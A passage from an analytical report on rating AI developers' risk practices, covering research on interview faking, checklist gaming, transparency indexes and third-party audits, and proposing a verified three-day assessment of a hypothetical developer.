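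Boyd and colleagues also summarize earlier studies of whole inspections. Two teams that assessed a large Australian teaching hospital at the same time agreed closely, which the researchers attributed to consistent use of standards. But Dutch nursing home inspectors differed significantly on 14 of 25 criteria. Another Dutch study found that inspectors with a highly structured form still interpreted its criteria very differently.

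Nursing home inspections have been more reliable in Australia than in the United States, and Australia's smaller number of standards may be one reason. Inspectors can keep a few broad standards in mind and discuss whether they have enough evidence for each. Larkfield's experts would struggle to do that with SaferAI's 65 items in three days. Turning the items into yes-or-no questions might raise agreement, but Ofsted's *The nuance of reliability studies* (2019) argues, without offering data, that such a checklist would be a poor way to judge the quality of education.

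### What carries over

The advice to have experts rate separately and then compare notes applies to companies as well as job applicants, because averaging reduces independent errors whatever the experts are rating. The later discussion is also worthwhile, since the inspectors Boyd and colleagues interviewed found such discussions useful for challenging doubtful ratings.

Organizers should also ask all developers the same questions and keep those questions the same from one assessment to the next. If the questions change along with a company's policy, nobody can tell whether a higher score reflects a better policy or an easier question. The evidence from the Dutch inspectors shows that keeping the wording the same isn't enough, so organizers should keep the anchored examples and practice cases the same too.

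The size of the gain in validity is much less certain. In hiring, revised estimates put the validity of structured interviews at about twice that of unstructured ones. Structure could plausibly help in assessing AI developers too, but the gain might be much smaller if experts using either format depend on the same company documents. Until someone tests both formats against later outcomes, organizers can reasonably claim that structure makes their ratings easier to compare and check, but not that it makes them twice as accurate.

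## How the assessed adapt to a known format

An organizer who keeps the same questions from one assessment to the next also lets developers learn them. By the second assessment, Larkfield's head of safety will know that the experts ask who can stop a release, and that a dated record of the latest review can earn a 3. The company might then have its board committee meet and keep minutes, which would be an improvement, or somebody might write up a short email exchange as a meeting. Job applicants have had a similar choice for decades, and psychologists have studied what they do.

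### How much applicants fake

In *Measuring Faking in the Employment Interview* (2007), Levashina and Campion define faking as consciously distorting an answer to improve a score or impression. This includes exaggerating past responsibilities, inventing an achievement, hiding a damaging fact or pretending to share the interviewer's opinions, but not describing a real achievement attractively. More than 90% of the undergraduate job candidates they surveyed had faked in some way. For behavior closer to lying, the figure ranged from 28% to 75%.

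Most of the faking was mild. When asked how much they had invented things, 85 students who had just been to a real interview gave an average answer of 1.6, on a scale where 1 meant "to no extent" and 2 meant "to a little extent". The average for flattery and feigned agreement was 2.6.

The same students later reported whether the interview had led to another interview or a job offer. Levashina and Campion estimated that a first-round candidate who neither invented nor hid anything had a 31% chance of success. Inventing things a little raised the estimate to 77%, while hiding things a little lowered it to 11%. They advise caution about these figures, which look too precise for 85 people. Students who invent stories may also be better at telling true ones. In their 2014 review, Levashina and colleagues describe a study of mock interviews in which candidates who invented things got lower ratings.

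Levashina and Campion write in *A Model of Faking Likelihood in the Employment Interview* (2006) that structured interviews give applicants less opportunity to distort their answers, but that some elements of structure may encourage distortion. They tested two of those elements in practice interviews with 151 students. Interviewers asked either past-behavior or situational questions, and either added follow-ups such as "Could you please elaborate?" or asked none. The table shows how much the students said they had faked, on a scale from 1 to 5.

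| Type of question | No follow-up | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Past-behavior | 1.41 | 1.83 |
| Situational | 1.65 | 1.98 |

Levashina and Campion had expected follow-up questions to discourage faking, but students said afterward that they had taken a follow-up as a hint about which answers mattered. Larkfield's experts might think they are being rigorous when they ask the head of safety to say more, but they could be giving the same kind of hint. None of the follow-ups in the experiment asked for evidence, so it doesn't show that a question like "Where is that decision recorded?" would backfire. Levashina and colleagues report that fewer people try to manage impressions in interviews for promotion, probably because the employer can check what they say.

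Interviewers can't reliably notice faking as it happens. Buehl, Melchers and colleagues (2018), in *Tell me sweet little lies*, cite research in which interviewers could barely detect it, and those with more hiring experience did no better.

### Knowing what is measured

Some applicants are good at working out what a question measures. Suppose an interviewer asks about an idea that colleagues opposed. An applicant who realizes that the question measures persuasion will describe how they won the colleagues over, while one who thinks it measures creativity will talk only about the idea.

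Buehl and colleagues cite several studies in which people who were better at identifying what an interview measured also scored higher in it. The same ability also goes with better job performance, presumably because somebody who can tell what an interviewer wants can often tell what a manager or a customer wants. Rewarding it may therefore not be a flaw in the interview, even if the employer meant to select for something else, such as persuasiveness.

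In their own experiment, 111 psychology students at a German university took the same structured interview twice, at least ten days apart. For one interview, the students dressed up, met a faculty member in a conference room and tried to come across as ideal candidates for an attractive master's program. The best 5% would get 50 euros each. For the other, they met a master's student in a department kitchen and were asked to answer honestly.

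Students scored higher when they were trying to impress. The gain was larger for those with higher cognitive ability and for those who were better at identifying what the questions measured. Scores from the interview in which students tried to impress also better predicted academic performance. Scores from the interview in which they answered honestly better predicted contextual performance, which means helping others and supporting the organization beyond what the role requires.

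Buehl and colleagues had predicted this pattern. Giving the answer an interviewer wants takes abilities that also help with academic work, whereas honest answers reveal more about personality and motivation. The two interviews differed in setting and interviewer, so the students' intentions may not explain the whole difference.

The parallel with AI developers is loose. A company that works out what assessors want and supplies it has shown some competence, and it will probably also file its reports to regulators on time. This is much weaker evidence that it would delay a profitable launch over a bad test result that nobody outside knew about. An assessment of safety maturity has to cover both competence and the willingness to delay, and polished answers may be evidence only of competence.

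An employer could also tell all applicants what the interview measures or give them the questions in advance. According to Levashina and colleagues, four studies found that this openness raises ratings. Maurer and colleagues, who told applicants what the interview measured, also found higher reliability and validity. Day and Carroll, who gave out the questions beforehand, found no loss of validity. Being open about the format therefore needn't make an interview less accurate. The argument for secrecy is that applicants' ability to guess what is measured is itself informative, and that this information is lost if everyone is told. But applicants post interview questions online, and these leaks help only the people who find them.

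Applicants in these studies learned what the interview measured or what it would ask, but they still had to come up with their own answers. SaferAI gives developers much more help, because it publishes its checklists along with the passages that earned other companies their points. A developer can use these to write a better framework without coming up with any of the ideas itself.

### A simple model of presentation

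Think of a developer's score as a sum:

score = practice + presentation + noise

Practice is what the company does about risk. Presentation is anything that raises the score without changing the practice, such as a clearer document or better-rehearsed staff. Noise is the raters' errors. Suppose the three are unrelated and their variances across developers are 1, 0.25 and 0.5. The correlation between score and practice is then:

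1 / √(1 + 0.25 + 0.5) = 0.76

If the organizers publish the format and every developer improves its presentation by the same amount, the variances stay the same, and so does the correlation. This inflates the grades without changing the ranking. For example, adding 0.4 to every company's score in the summer 2026 AI Safety Index would leave the order unchanged, but the three failing companies would all pass. That matters to anyone who uses the grade as a pass mark, such as an insurer that refuses to cover companies with an F.

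If some developers hire consultants to prepare them and others don't, presentation will vary more. Raising its variance to 1.5 gives:

1 / √(1 + 1.5 + 0.5) = 0.58

Uneven gains like this occur in hiring. *Do applicants fake?* found that 30% to 50% of applicants raised their scores on a personality test when applying for a job, which changed the ranking enough to affect who would be hired. It had no data on job performance, so it can't show how much validity the test lost.

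The raters' agreement would not reveal the problem. If all the noise comes from individual raters, their shared response to polish raises the correlation between two raters' scores from 0.71 before the change (1.25 / 1.75) to 0.83 after it (2.5 / 3).

The model so far assumes that good presenters are no better or worse at managing risk than anyone else. The table shows the correlation between score and practice in each case without that assumption.

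| Correlation between practice and presentation | Presentation varies little (0.25) | Presentation varies a lot (1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

Publishing the format does little harm when the careful companies are also the good presenters, which is roughly what happened with the German students' academic performance. If companies with weak practices put the most effort into looking good, the score becomes almost useless. Nobody has measured which row describes AI developers. A large company with weak practices and a big policy department would belong in the top row, as would a small, careful one that writes badly.

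Language models could raise or lower the correlation. An applicant can give a standard question to a chatbot and get a fluent answer in seconds, and a developer can do the same with a checklist. If this mainly helps poor writers catch up, presentation will vary less, and the correlation could rise as far as 0.82, its value when presentation doesn't vary at all. If only some developers do it, presentation will vary more and the correlation will fall.

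### Writing to the checklist

G42 came third of the twelve companies that SaferAI rated, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, so G42 may have had help from people who knew what the raters would look for.

A rank in the top three of twelve is weak evidence, because a company picked at random would land there a quarter of the time. The scores for each group of items are more informative.

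| Group of items | G42 | Median of the twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 17% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 18% | 17% |
| Risk treatment | 24% | 21% |
| Risk governance | 38% | 20% |

G42 scored close to the median on everything except governance, where only Anthropic scored higher. With a median governance score, it would have finished fifth, at about 20%. Its governance points came from commitments such as an annual external audit, anonymous reporting of violations, and sharing information about threats with the UAE government. A company can add such commitments to a document quite easily, so the pattern is consistent with coaching.

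But it also fits a company that took good advice. Other industries have long experience with audits and reporting channels, so an outside adviser can help most with governance. G42 also missed some easy points. No company scored above 10% for having a process to discover unknown kinds of risk, and a few sentences describing one would have put G42 ahead of the whole industry on that item. An adviser who was only filling in the checklist would probably not have left that out.

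Whether the help improved G42's practice depends on what happened after publication. A single report from an annual external audit would be better evidence than any further analysis of the wording. There is reason for doubt because, as Stelling and colleagues mention, companies outside the group of leading developers may face less pressure to carry out their commitments, which makes ambitious ones easier to publish. Such companies earned the highest score on 16 of the 65 items.

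Any developer can now get much of the same help for free. Stelling and colleagues calculate a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score that the twelve companies' best commitments would earn together, and offer it as proof that better frameworks are feasible. A company that only wants a better score could also treat it as a target and reach 54% by copying its rivals' text, which would put it 20 points above Anthropic.

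Copying the governance commitments alone would achieve a lot. The best available passages on governance are together worth 75%. A company at the median in the other three groups would then score:

(16 + 17 + 21 + 75) / 4 = 32%

That score is one point below OpenAI's and nearly double the median of 18%. The company would have promised a board committee, an annual audit and protection for whistleblowers, but it need not have put any of them in place by the day of the rating.

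Copied promises carry some risk for the company. Since SaferAI marks down vague wording, the company would have to copy the firm versions to score well. In California, a large developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. For a company about to launch a profitable model, such a fine may be a weak deterrent.

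### A promise to disclose

A rating based on a company's promises can miss what the company does later, as xAI's case shows. In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework with specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July, it released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having committed to share evaluation results. The model's results on tests of cyberattack skills exceeded the draft's thresholds. In August, xAI published the final framework without those thresholds.

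Stelling and colleagues found no change log or stated reason for the change, so outsiders can't tell why xAI made it. Companies are still learning how to set thresholds, and xAI may have decided that these were badly chosen, or it may have just removed a limit that its model had already passed.

xAI nevertheless tied for the highest score of the twelve, 75%, on the item about telling the public about risks. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which checks what companies have disclosed, gave xAI 14 points out of 100 in 2025 for an earlier model, Grok 3. Only Midjourney scored as low. The two assessments differ in scope, since the Transparency Index also covers training data, energy use and much else. Even so, a reader who saw only the 75% would have overestimated how much xAI discloses.

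### Three rounds of the Transparency Index

The Transparency Index has run three times, so it offers a rare chance to see how AI developers respond to a published list of items. Each round scored companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each indicator satisfied.

| Round | Companies | Who compiled the evidence | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers, from public sources | 37 | 54 |
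| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; researchers for the other six | 41 | 95 |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) used the same indicators as the 2023 index, but the average score rose 21 points, partly because the researchers changed how they collected evidence. Instead of searching for it themselves, they asked each company for a report that addressed every indicator. Information that companies made public through this process added 14.2 points to the average, which would otherwise have been about 44. Some of the remaining rise could reflect the different mix of companies, or facts that were public in 2023 but that the researchers had missed.

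A company that publishes its carbon emissions to earn a point becomes more transparent whatever its motive, so it would be unfair to call those 14 points gaming. Disclosure is unusual because the practice being measured is writing something down, whereas a company can promise in writing to test its models without having tested any.

Gains made for an assessment may not last. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, raised its Transparency Index score from 25 to 75 in 2024, partly by disclosing the computing power, energy and emissions behind its model. In 2025, when the index assessed a newer model, the company no longer disclosed any of the three, though it still scored 66.

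The drop in 2025 is even harder to interpret than the rise. Stanford CRFM had said from the start that it would adjust the indicators as the field changed. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) kept only nine of them unchanged, replaced 55 with new ones, and rewrote, split or merged the rest. They made several stricter because companies had been earning points for empty statements. A company used to get a point for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but it now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model for. Other indicators became easier. For instance, a company now has to name only its five largest data sources instead of all of them.

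The mix of companies also changed, and only seven wrote their own reports, compared with 14 the year before. All seven had also written reports in 2024, so comparing their scores across the two years removes some of these complications. Five of them lost points: Amazon lost 2, Google 6, AI21 Labs 9, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. The change in who compiled the evidence can't explain those losses. Stricter indicators and less disclosure both could, but the totals don't show how much each contributed. Wan and colleagues found some cases in which a company had stopped disclosing a fact.

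Scores can also change considerably in a few weeks. In the 2025 round, each company received its provisional scores and had a chance to respond. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators and gained 9.7 points, nearly a quarter of the average final score. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Some of these points came from correcting the researchers' mistakes and others from new disclosures, but a company that didn't reply would have missed both. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores depend considerably on how much effort companies put in.

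Effort also varied enough to reorder the ranking. Of the six companies that appeared in all three rounds, Meta and OpenAI were the top two in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025. The five large developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all finished in the middle of the 2025 table. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

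Language models have made it easier to prepare for an assessment like this. Wan and colleagues built an agent on Anthropic's Claude 4 to search the public documents of the six companies that sent no report. On average, it found information that the researchers had missed for 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found for eight. It also returned irrelevant passages that looked relevant, so the researchers had to check everything. A developer could use a similar agent to find which of SaferAI's 65 items its own framework doesn't mention. Some of the text the agent then suggested would probably only look relevant.

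### Charm, reputation and access

Without a checklist, companies can't tailor their answers to its items, but they can still influence the people who make the judgment. In a meta-analysis that Levashina and colleagues summarize, job applicants' attempts to make a good impression correlated more strongly with their ratings in less structured interviews. The table gives these correlations.

| Tactics | Less structured | More structured |
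|---|---|---|
| Verbal, such as self-promotion | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Nonverbal, such as smiling and eye contact | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Structure reduces the effect of charm, but much of it remains, and it can begin before the interview does. In one study, interviewers' impressions from small talk were related to their later ratings and to actual job offers. Some of this effect is valid, because an applicant who makes a good impression in two minutes may also be good at serving customers, but a developer's ability to charm visitors is unrelated to how it protects its model weights.

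Reputation can have a similar effect without anyone trying. An expert who has admired Larkfield's published research for years may assume, on hearing that the board's minutes are missing, that somebody misfiled them. At a company known for cutting corners, the same expert might assume that the meeting never happened. An expert weighing the evidence as a whole can make either assumption without noticing, whereas both companies would get a 2 on the scale for stopping a release.

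A company also controls much of what assessors see. Larkfield chose the two people the experts will interview, and it could have offered its most thoughtful engineer rather than the one who runs the tests under deadline. Even METR, which spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, depended on the company for its data. Selective access affects structured assessments too, since assessors with a checklist can't force a company to produce a document. But they give a visibly low score to an item with no evidence, while assessors giving an overall verdict can overlook the gap.

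Personal ties are harder to avoid in a field this small. The people who know enough to assess a developer have often worked for one, advised one or applied to one. Structured assessments have the same problem, as SaferAI's work for G42 shows. A co-author of the 2025 Transparency Index took a job at Google that October. Wan and colleagues disclose this and state that the scores were final by then and that another author reviewed the co-author's contributions. Google's score had fallen by six points. A skeptical reader can also see in the published report why Google did or didn't get each point, whereas readers would have only the grade if a member of a holistic panel took a similar job.

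### Which is easier to detect

Gaming a checklist leaves more evidence than gaming a holistic assessment. Frameworks are public and dated, so anybody can compare two versions or look for a passage that one company took from another. Because both texts were available, Stelling and colleagues noticed that xAI's February draft said what the company "would" do where the August version says "may". Publishing separate scores for each item also helps. Without the component scores that SaferAI published alongside the total, readers could not have seen that G42's advantage came almost entirely from governance.

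That evidence often arrives late. The raters could not have known from xAI's promise that the company would release a model without a card, because this could be checked only after the release. Comparing texts can show that a company copied a commitment, but not whether the company means to keep it.

An expert reading holistically may do better in a single assessment. Norvale's framework earned 75% for a detailed description of a Release Safety Board that could not show a single decision. A rater using the generic levels had to reward the detail, while a good engineer might have become suspicious after two paragraphs and would have been free to reflect that in the grade. Experts may not do this reliably, though, since interviewers are poor at detecting faking.

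A company's charm or reputation can raise its grade and leave almost no trace. The company may have said nothing false, and the expert may sincerely believe that the evidence alone decided the grade. An organizer could look for the effect by asking experts who had never met the staff to grade the same written evidence. But if the experts who had met them gave higher grades, the staff might have charmed those experts or told them something true that the documents left out. An outsider who sees only a letter grade has no way to check for the effect.

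Developers can probably game a checklist with less effort than a holistic assessment, and many can do it at once by copying the same sentences. An organizer who has to choose between the two should still prefer the checklist, because developers who game it leave a public text, provided someone later checks what the company did.

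## A short assessment whose format is public

A published checklist is harder to game if somebody checks the answers. Suppose Larkfield has had months to study and prepare for the items, the rating scales and the combination rule. Three experts with three days can still catch the company exaggerating, because it doesn't know which of its claims they will check.

### Three days at Larkfield

The three days start when the experts open the dossier, so the organizers have to choose the items and gather the evidence beforehand. Nobody has tested this whole sequence on AI developers, and the times are estimates. Some evidence from hiring, inspections or company ratings supports each step.

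| Step | Time | People | Finding behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose 12 items, their scales and the rule | Two days, once for all developers | Two organizers, a few outside experts | ESG agencies disagreed mainly about what to measure and how |
| Compile the dossier | Two days per developer | Two researchers, searching separately | Extra raters can't correct a gap in a file they all share |
| Practice on old cases, then rate the documents alone | Day 1 | Three experts | Averaging removes only the errors that raters make independently |
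| Interview staff separately | Day 2, morning | Three experts, 12 employees | Hamburg's medical school got reliable scores from many short interviews |
| Check five claims | Day 2, afternoon | Three experts, one employee who can open the records | School inspectors agreed more after checking what leaders had told them |
| Rate again alone, then apply the rule | Day 3, morning | Three experts, one organizer | Rules predicted job performance better than judges did |
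| Record an overall judgment | Day 3, afternoon | Three experts | Army interviewers' intuition was useful after they had scored separate traits |

Twelve items are about as many as the experts can handle. At 20 minutes per item, rating the dossier takes four hours, whereas SaferAI's 65 items would take nearly 22. The organizers could start with California's Senate Bill 53, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover, such as how the company sets danger thresholds and protects unreleased model weights. The law requires companies to describe their approach, so the organizers should turn each subject into a question about conduct. "How do you protect your weights?" could become "Who could copy the weights last month, and when did you last revoke someone's access?"

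One researcher collects Larkfield's own documents for the dossier, and the other looks for news stories, court records and accounts from former staff. They also list 20 claims that a record could prove wrong, such as "The board committee reviewed the last release" or "Outside testers had the final model for two weeks." Larkfield may correct the dossier, but only with records that existed before the organizers announced the assessment. Newer records, which the company may have written because of the assessment, can count in the next one.

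On the first day, the experts spend an hour scoring extracts from old dossiers and comparing the results. They then rate all 12 items alone and submit their ratings that evening. The organizers keep these ratings even if the experts later change their minds.

The next morning, each expert holds four half-hour conversations on different items and rates each answer immediately. Larkfield supplies a list of staff whose work covers each item, and the organizers draw names from it. They make one exception by having different experts ask the head of safety and the engineer who runs the tests about the last disputed release.

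A check might take one expert two hours, so five checks fill most of the afternoon. That evening, Larkfield receives the experts' factual findings without the ratings and has until 11 the next morning to correct mistakes. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving audited companies this kind of opportunity and putting their objections on the record, so that readers can see how the auditors dealt with them.

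On the last day, the experts read one another's notes and the results of the checks, then individually rate all 12 items again. The organizers take the middle rating on each item and apply the published rule, including its floors for testing and for stopping a release. The experts discuss the company as a whole only after this step. The venture capital firm described in MIT Sloan Management Review bans summary narratives until everyone can see all the ratings.

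Each expert writes an overall judgment before the discussion starts, and backs any departure from the score with a fact that the others can verify. The organizers publish the departure next to the unchanged score.

### What Larkfield may know in advance

Larkfield should get the items, scales, weights and floors well before the assessment. It can't improve a practice if it doesn't know the practice counts, and an insurer can't sensibly use a score without knowing what went into it. Publishing the format also constrains the organizers, since anyone can check whether they applied the same rule to a company the organizers dislike. And it probably reduces accuracy only slightly, at least judging by job interviews in which applicants knew what the interviewer was measuring.

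The organizers should also announce how many claims they will check. Until the assessment is over, they should keep secret which claims those are, which employees they will interview and what follow-up questions they will ask.

Brundage and colleagues make a similar distinction for tests of AI models. Auditors would work from criteria set in advance, but companies would promise not to view, keep or train on the test questions without permission. Auditors could also put marked text in the questions so they could later detect whether a model had trained on them. The organizers can't protect interview questions this way, because once an employee has heard a question, Larkfield knows it. They therefore need several follow-ups for each item and should retire the ones they use.

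Secrecy also creates a fairness problem, because a company with a low score may suspect that it got harder questions than its rivals. To prevent this, the organizers can deposit the full list of follow-up questions with an outside body before the first assessment and afterward publish the ones they asked. They can also use numbers from a public lottery draw to select the claims and the employees, so the company can confirm that nobody chose them to embarrass it.

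Random selection is also harder on employees. An engineer who has never spoken to an outsider may be nervous, or may worry about contradicting a manager. The published results should not name anyone, but in a company of 300, managers will know who took part. If someone declines, the organizers should draw another name and shouldn't count the refusal against Larkfield unless refusals become a pattern.

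Follow-up questions need care too, because the students in the practice interviews described earlier took a request to elaborate as a hint. Larkfield's experts should ask for a date, a name or a document. Such a request gives away less about the answer they hope for, and the reply is easier to check.

### Five claims out of twenty

Suppose four of Larkfield's 20 claims are false and the experts check five at random. The chance that all five are true is the chance of drawing a true claim five times in a row, so:

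chance of finding at least one false claim = 1 − (16/20 × 15/19 × 14/18 × 13/17 × 12/16) = 0.72

If only one claim is false, the chance is 5/20, or 0.25. The table gives the chances for other numbers of checks.

| Claims checked | 1 false | 2 false | 4 false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.96 |

Five checks are therefore reasonably likely to catch a company that exaggerates habitually, but unlikely to catch a single lie. A clean result also doesn't rule out habitual exaggeration, because if eight of the 20 claims were false, all five checks would still come out clean about 5% of the time.

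These figures assume that a check always exposes a false claim. If it does so only 70% of the time, perhaps because somebody has backdated a record, the chance of catching a company with four false claims falls from 0.72 to 0.56.

Some claims are too important to leave to random selection. The organizers could announce that they will always check one claim about testing and one about stopping a release, the two items with floors, and draw the other three at random from the remaining 18. Announcing this does little harm, because the easiest way to prepare for it is to keep proper records. But fixing two of the checks leaves fewer for the other claims, and if all four false claims are among those 18, the chance of finding at least one drops to 0.55.

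A company that is thinking about lying will also consider what happens if it gets caught. Suppose a false claim raises Larkfield's rating on one item from 2 to 4, and the experts cut the rating to 0 if they discover the lie. With five random checks, the average effect of lying is still a gain of one point:

0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1

A developer could expect to gain from lying unless the penalty for getting caught were more than six points, and the whole item is worth only four. The organizers can add to the penalty by publishing the false claim next to the score. They can also withhold the verdict until somebody has checked the other 15 claims, which would take about 30 more hours of expert time. Before doing either, they should hear Larkfield's explanation, since some false claims will be honest mistakes.

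### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

There is good evidence that checks like these can change behavior, though it comes from Indian factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat. Plants with high pollution potential had to choose and pay their own auditors, who were supposed to measure emissions during three visits a year. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, well below the cost of the measurements, so some auditors probably skipped some of them.

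Auditors filed false reports even though, on paper, they could lose their licenses for it. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, while independent measurements found that 59% did. The auditors put 73% of their readings just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, but only 19% of the independent readings fell in that range.

The experiment covered 473 plants and put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system with four changes:

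- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Everyone knew the rate, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, the more accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better auditors.

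The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The average depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues have good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

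The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the money had its own effect. There is also tentative evidence that the repeat visits helped. Auditors in the old system became more accurate after one of their plants received a surprise check.

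The colleges checked the auditors' work as well as the plants. At Larkfield, a second team could do the same by repeating some of the experts' checks without warning a week or two later. Larkfield also shouldn't choose or pay its own assessors. Insurers or a foundation could pay into a common fund, and the organizers could assign experts to developers at random, after excluding anyone with a financial stake in the company.

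The old system in Gujarat already had strict rules and severe penalties, so a warning that the experts "may verify" answers will probably achieve little unless companies see them checking. The plants also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off utilities to about one in ten of them in the year before the study. Larkfield's experts have no such power, so their findings will matter only if an insurer, a customer or an official acts on them.

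Safety claims are also harder to check than smoke, because a second team can measure the smoke from the same chimney ten days later but can't measure whether a board committee thought seriously about a release. The experts should therefore choose claims about facts that leave evidence, such as who attended the meeting, what they read beforehand and what they decided.

### Getting access to the records

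None of this works if Larkfield refuses to give access to its files. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit, each requiring more access than the one below. The costs they give are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors can find | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Practice that differs from the documents |
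| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Careless practice and cherry-picked test results in the areas they examine | Problems elsewhere; long-running concealment |
| 3 | Years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

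In January 2026, they considered the first and lightest level achievable, the third very difficult at best, and the fourth infeasible for now. They recommended the first level as a minimum for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

The three-day assessment at Larkfield involves far less work than the lightest audit, and the experts don't test the model. But they do ask for the release record, which is a second-level method, whereas first-level auditors accept most of what a company tells them without checking it. The experts could truthfully report that Larkfield followed its review procedure for the one release they checked, but not for any others, and they shouldn't describe their work as an audit at either level.

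If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do. The experts should first offer an alternative. If the minutes contain trade secrets, Larkfield could black out those passages or let one expert read the original in its office. If Larkfield still refuses, the experts should rate the item as though no minutes existed and say why.

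California's SB 53 helps private assessors, although it gives them no right to see a company's files. Large developers must follow the framework they publish, and if they materially change it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When they release a new model, they must summarize their risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved. If they black out part of a document, they must explain why and keep the full version for five years.

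The law also bans large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban extends beyond published documents, so it may well cover an answer to one of Larkfield's experts. But it applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. With 300 employees, Larkfield could easily fall below either threshold.

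SB 53 requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require an audit. An earlier draft would have required one every year from 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group ARI argues that without independent verification the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. ARI also objects that a company can drop a commitment just by publishing a new policy.

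California has since started to regulate the auditors themselves. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported on two laws in September. One creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors, with approval criteria due by May 2027. The other sets up a mandatory register of AI auditors from 2029. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that neither law requires developers to be audited, though the governor has asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory verification.

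The European Union asks for more in its *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary way for companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models to comply with EU law. Signatories agree to have qualified outsiders test a model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the company has searched for testers and found none. They also give the EU's AI Office a report on each model, redacted only where national security laws require it, though the public may get only a summary.

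That report has to describe how the company decided to go ahead with the model. If Larkfield has signed up, it should already have written an account of the decision that the board committee was supposed to review, and the experts can ask to see it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could begin demanding information and access to models on August 2, 2026. The experts have no such authority, so they need Larkfield's consent.

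Signatories also include at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Larkfield's experts could request the same. If a fault in the test spoils one transcript in five, a random sample of five has a 67% chance of including at least one spoiled transcript. Reading these samples is a better use of three days than repeating the tests, since under the same code 20 working days is a suitable period for most of them.

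### Testing the design

Organizers who recommend this format should find out whether it works. For example, if they assess twelve developers in a round, they could draw four by lot after the first team finishes and have a second team reassess them within a few weeks. The second team would get a newly compiled dossier, interview different employees and not see the first team's ratings.

MIT Sloan Management Review calls a comparison between supposedly interchangeable professionals a "noise audit", and reports that their evaluations often differ by 50% or more. Four developers are too few to estimate the reliability of the total score. If the two teams' totals correlated at 0.70, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.80 to 0.99. With all twelve developers, the range would still be 0.21 to 0.91. But four developers give 48 pairs of item ratings, enough to show which items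 the teams repeatedly disagree about, so the organizers can rewrite those items before the next round.

Larkfield may fix its record-keeping after the first visit, and some of the disagreement between the teams would then reflect that change rather than the raters' judgment. The second team should therefore note the date of every record it relies on, so the organizers can set aside anything created between the visits.

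To test whether structure helps, the organizers also need holistic verdicts on the same companies. They could draw six of the twelve developers and have another three experts judge each one without items, scales or a formula. They should assign experts to the two formats at random. The holistic panel needs the same dossier, hours with staff and results from the five checks. Otherwise, the structured panel might do better only because it had seen the board's records.

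Before anyone sees the results, every expert on both panels estimates the probability of ten events at each company over the next six months. One event might be "Larkfield's board committee will approve the next release in writing before launch." Each event needs a deadline and a rule for deciding whether it happened, and the person who applies the rule shouldn't know what either panel predicted.

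The organizers can score each prediction by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25. If one expert says 80% and another says 60%, they score 0.04 and 0.16 if the event happens, and 0.64 and 0.36 if it doesn't.

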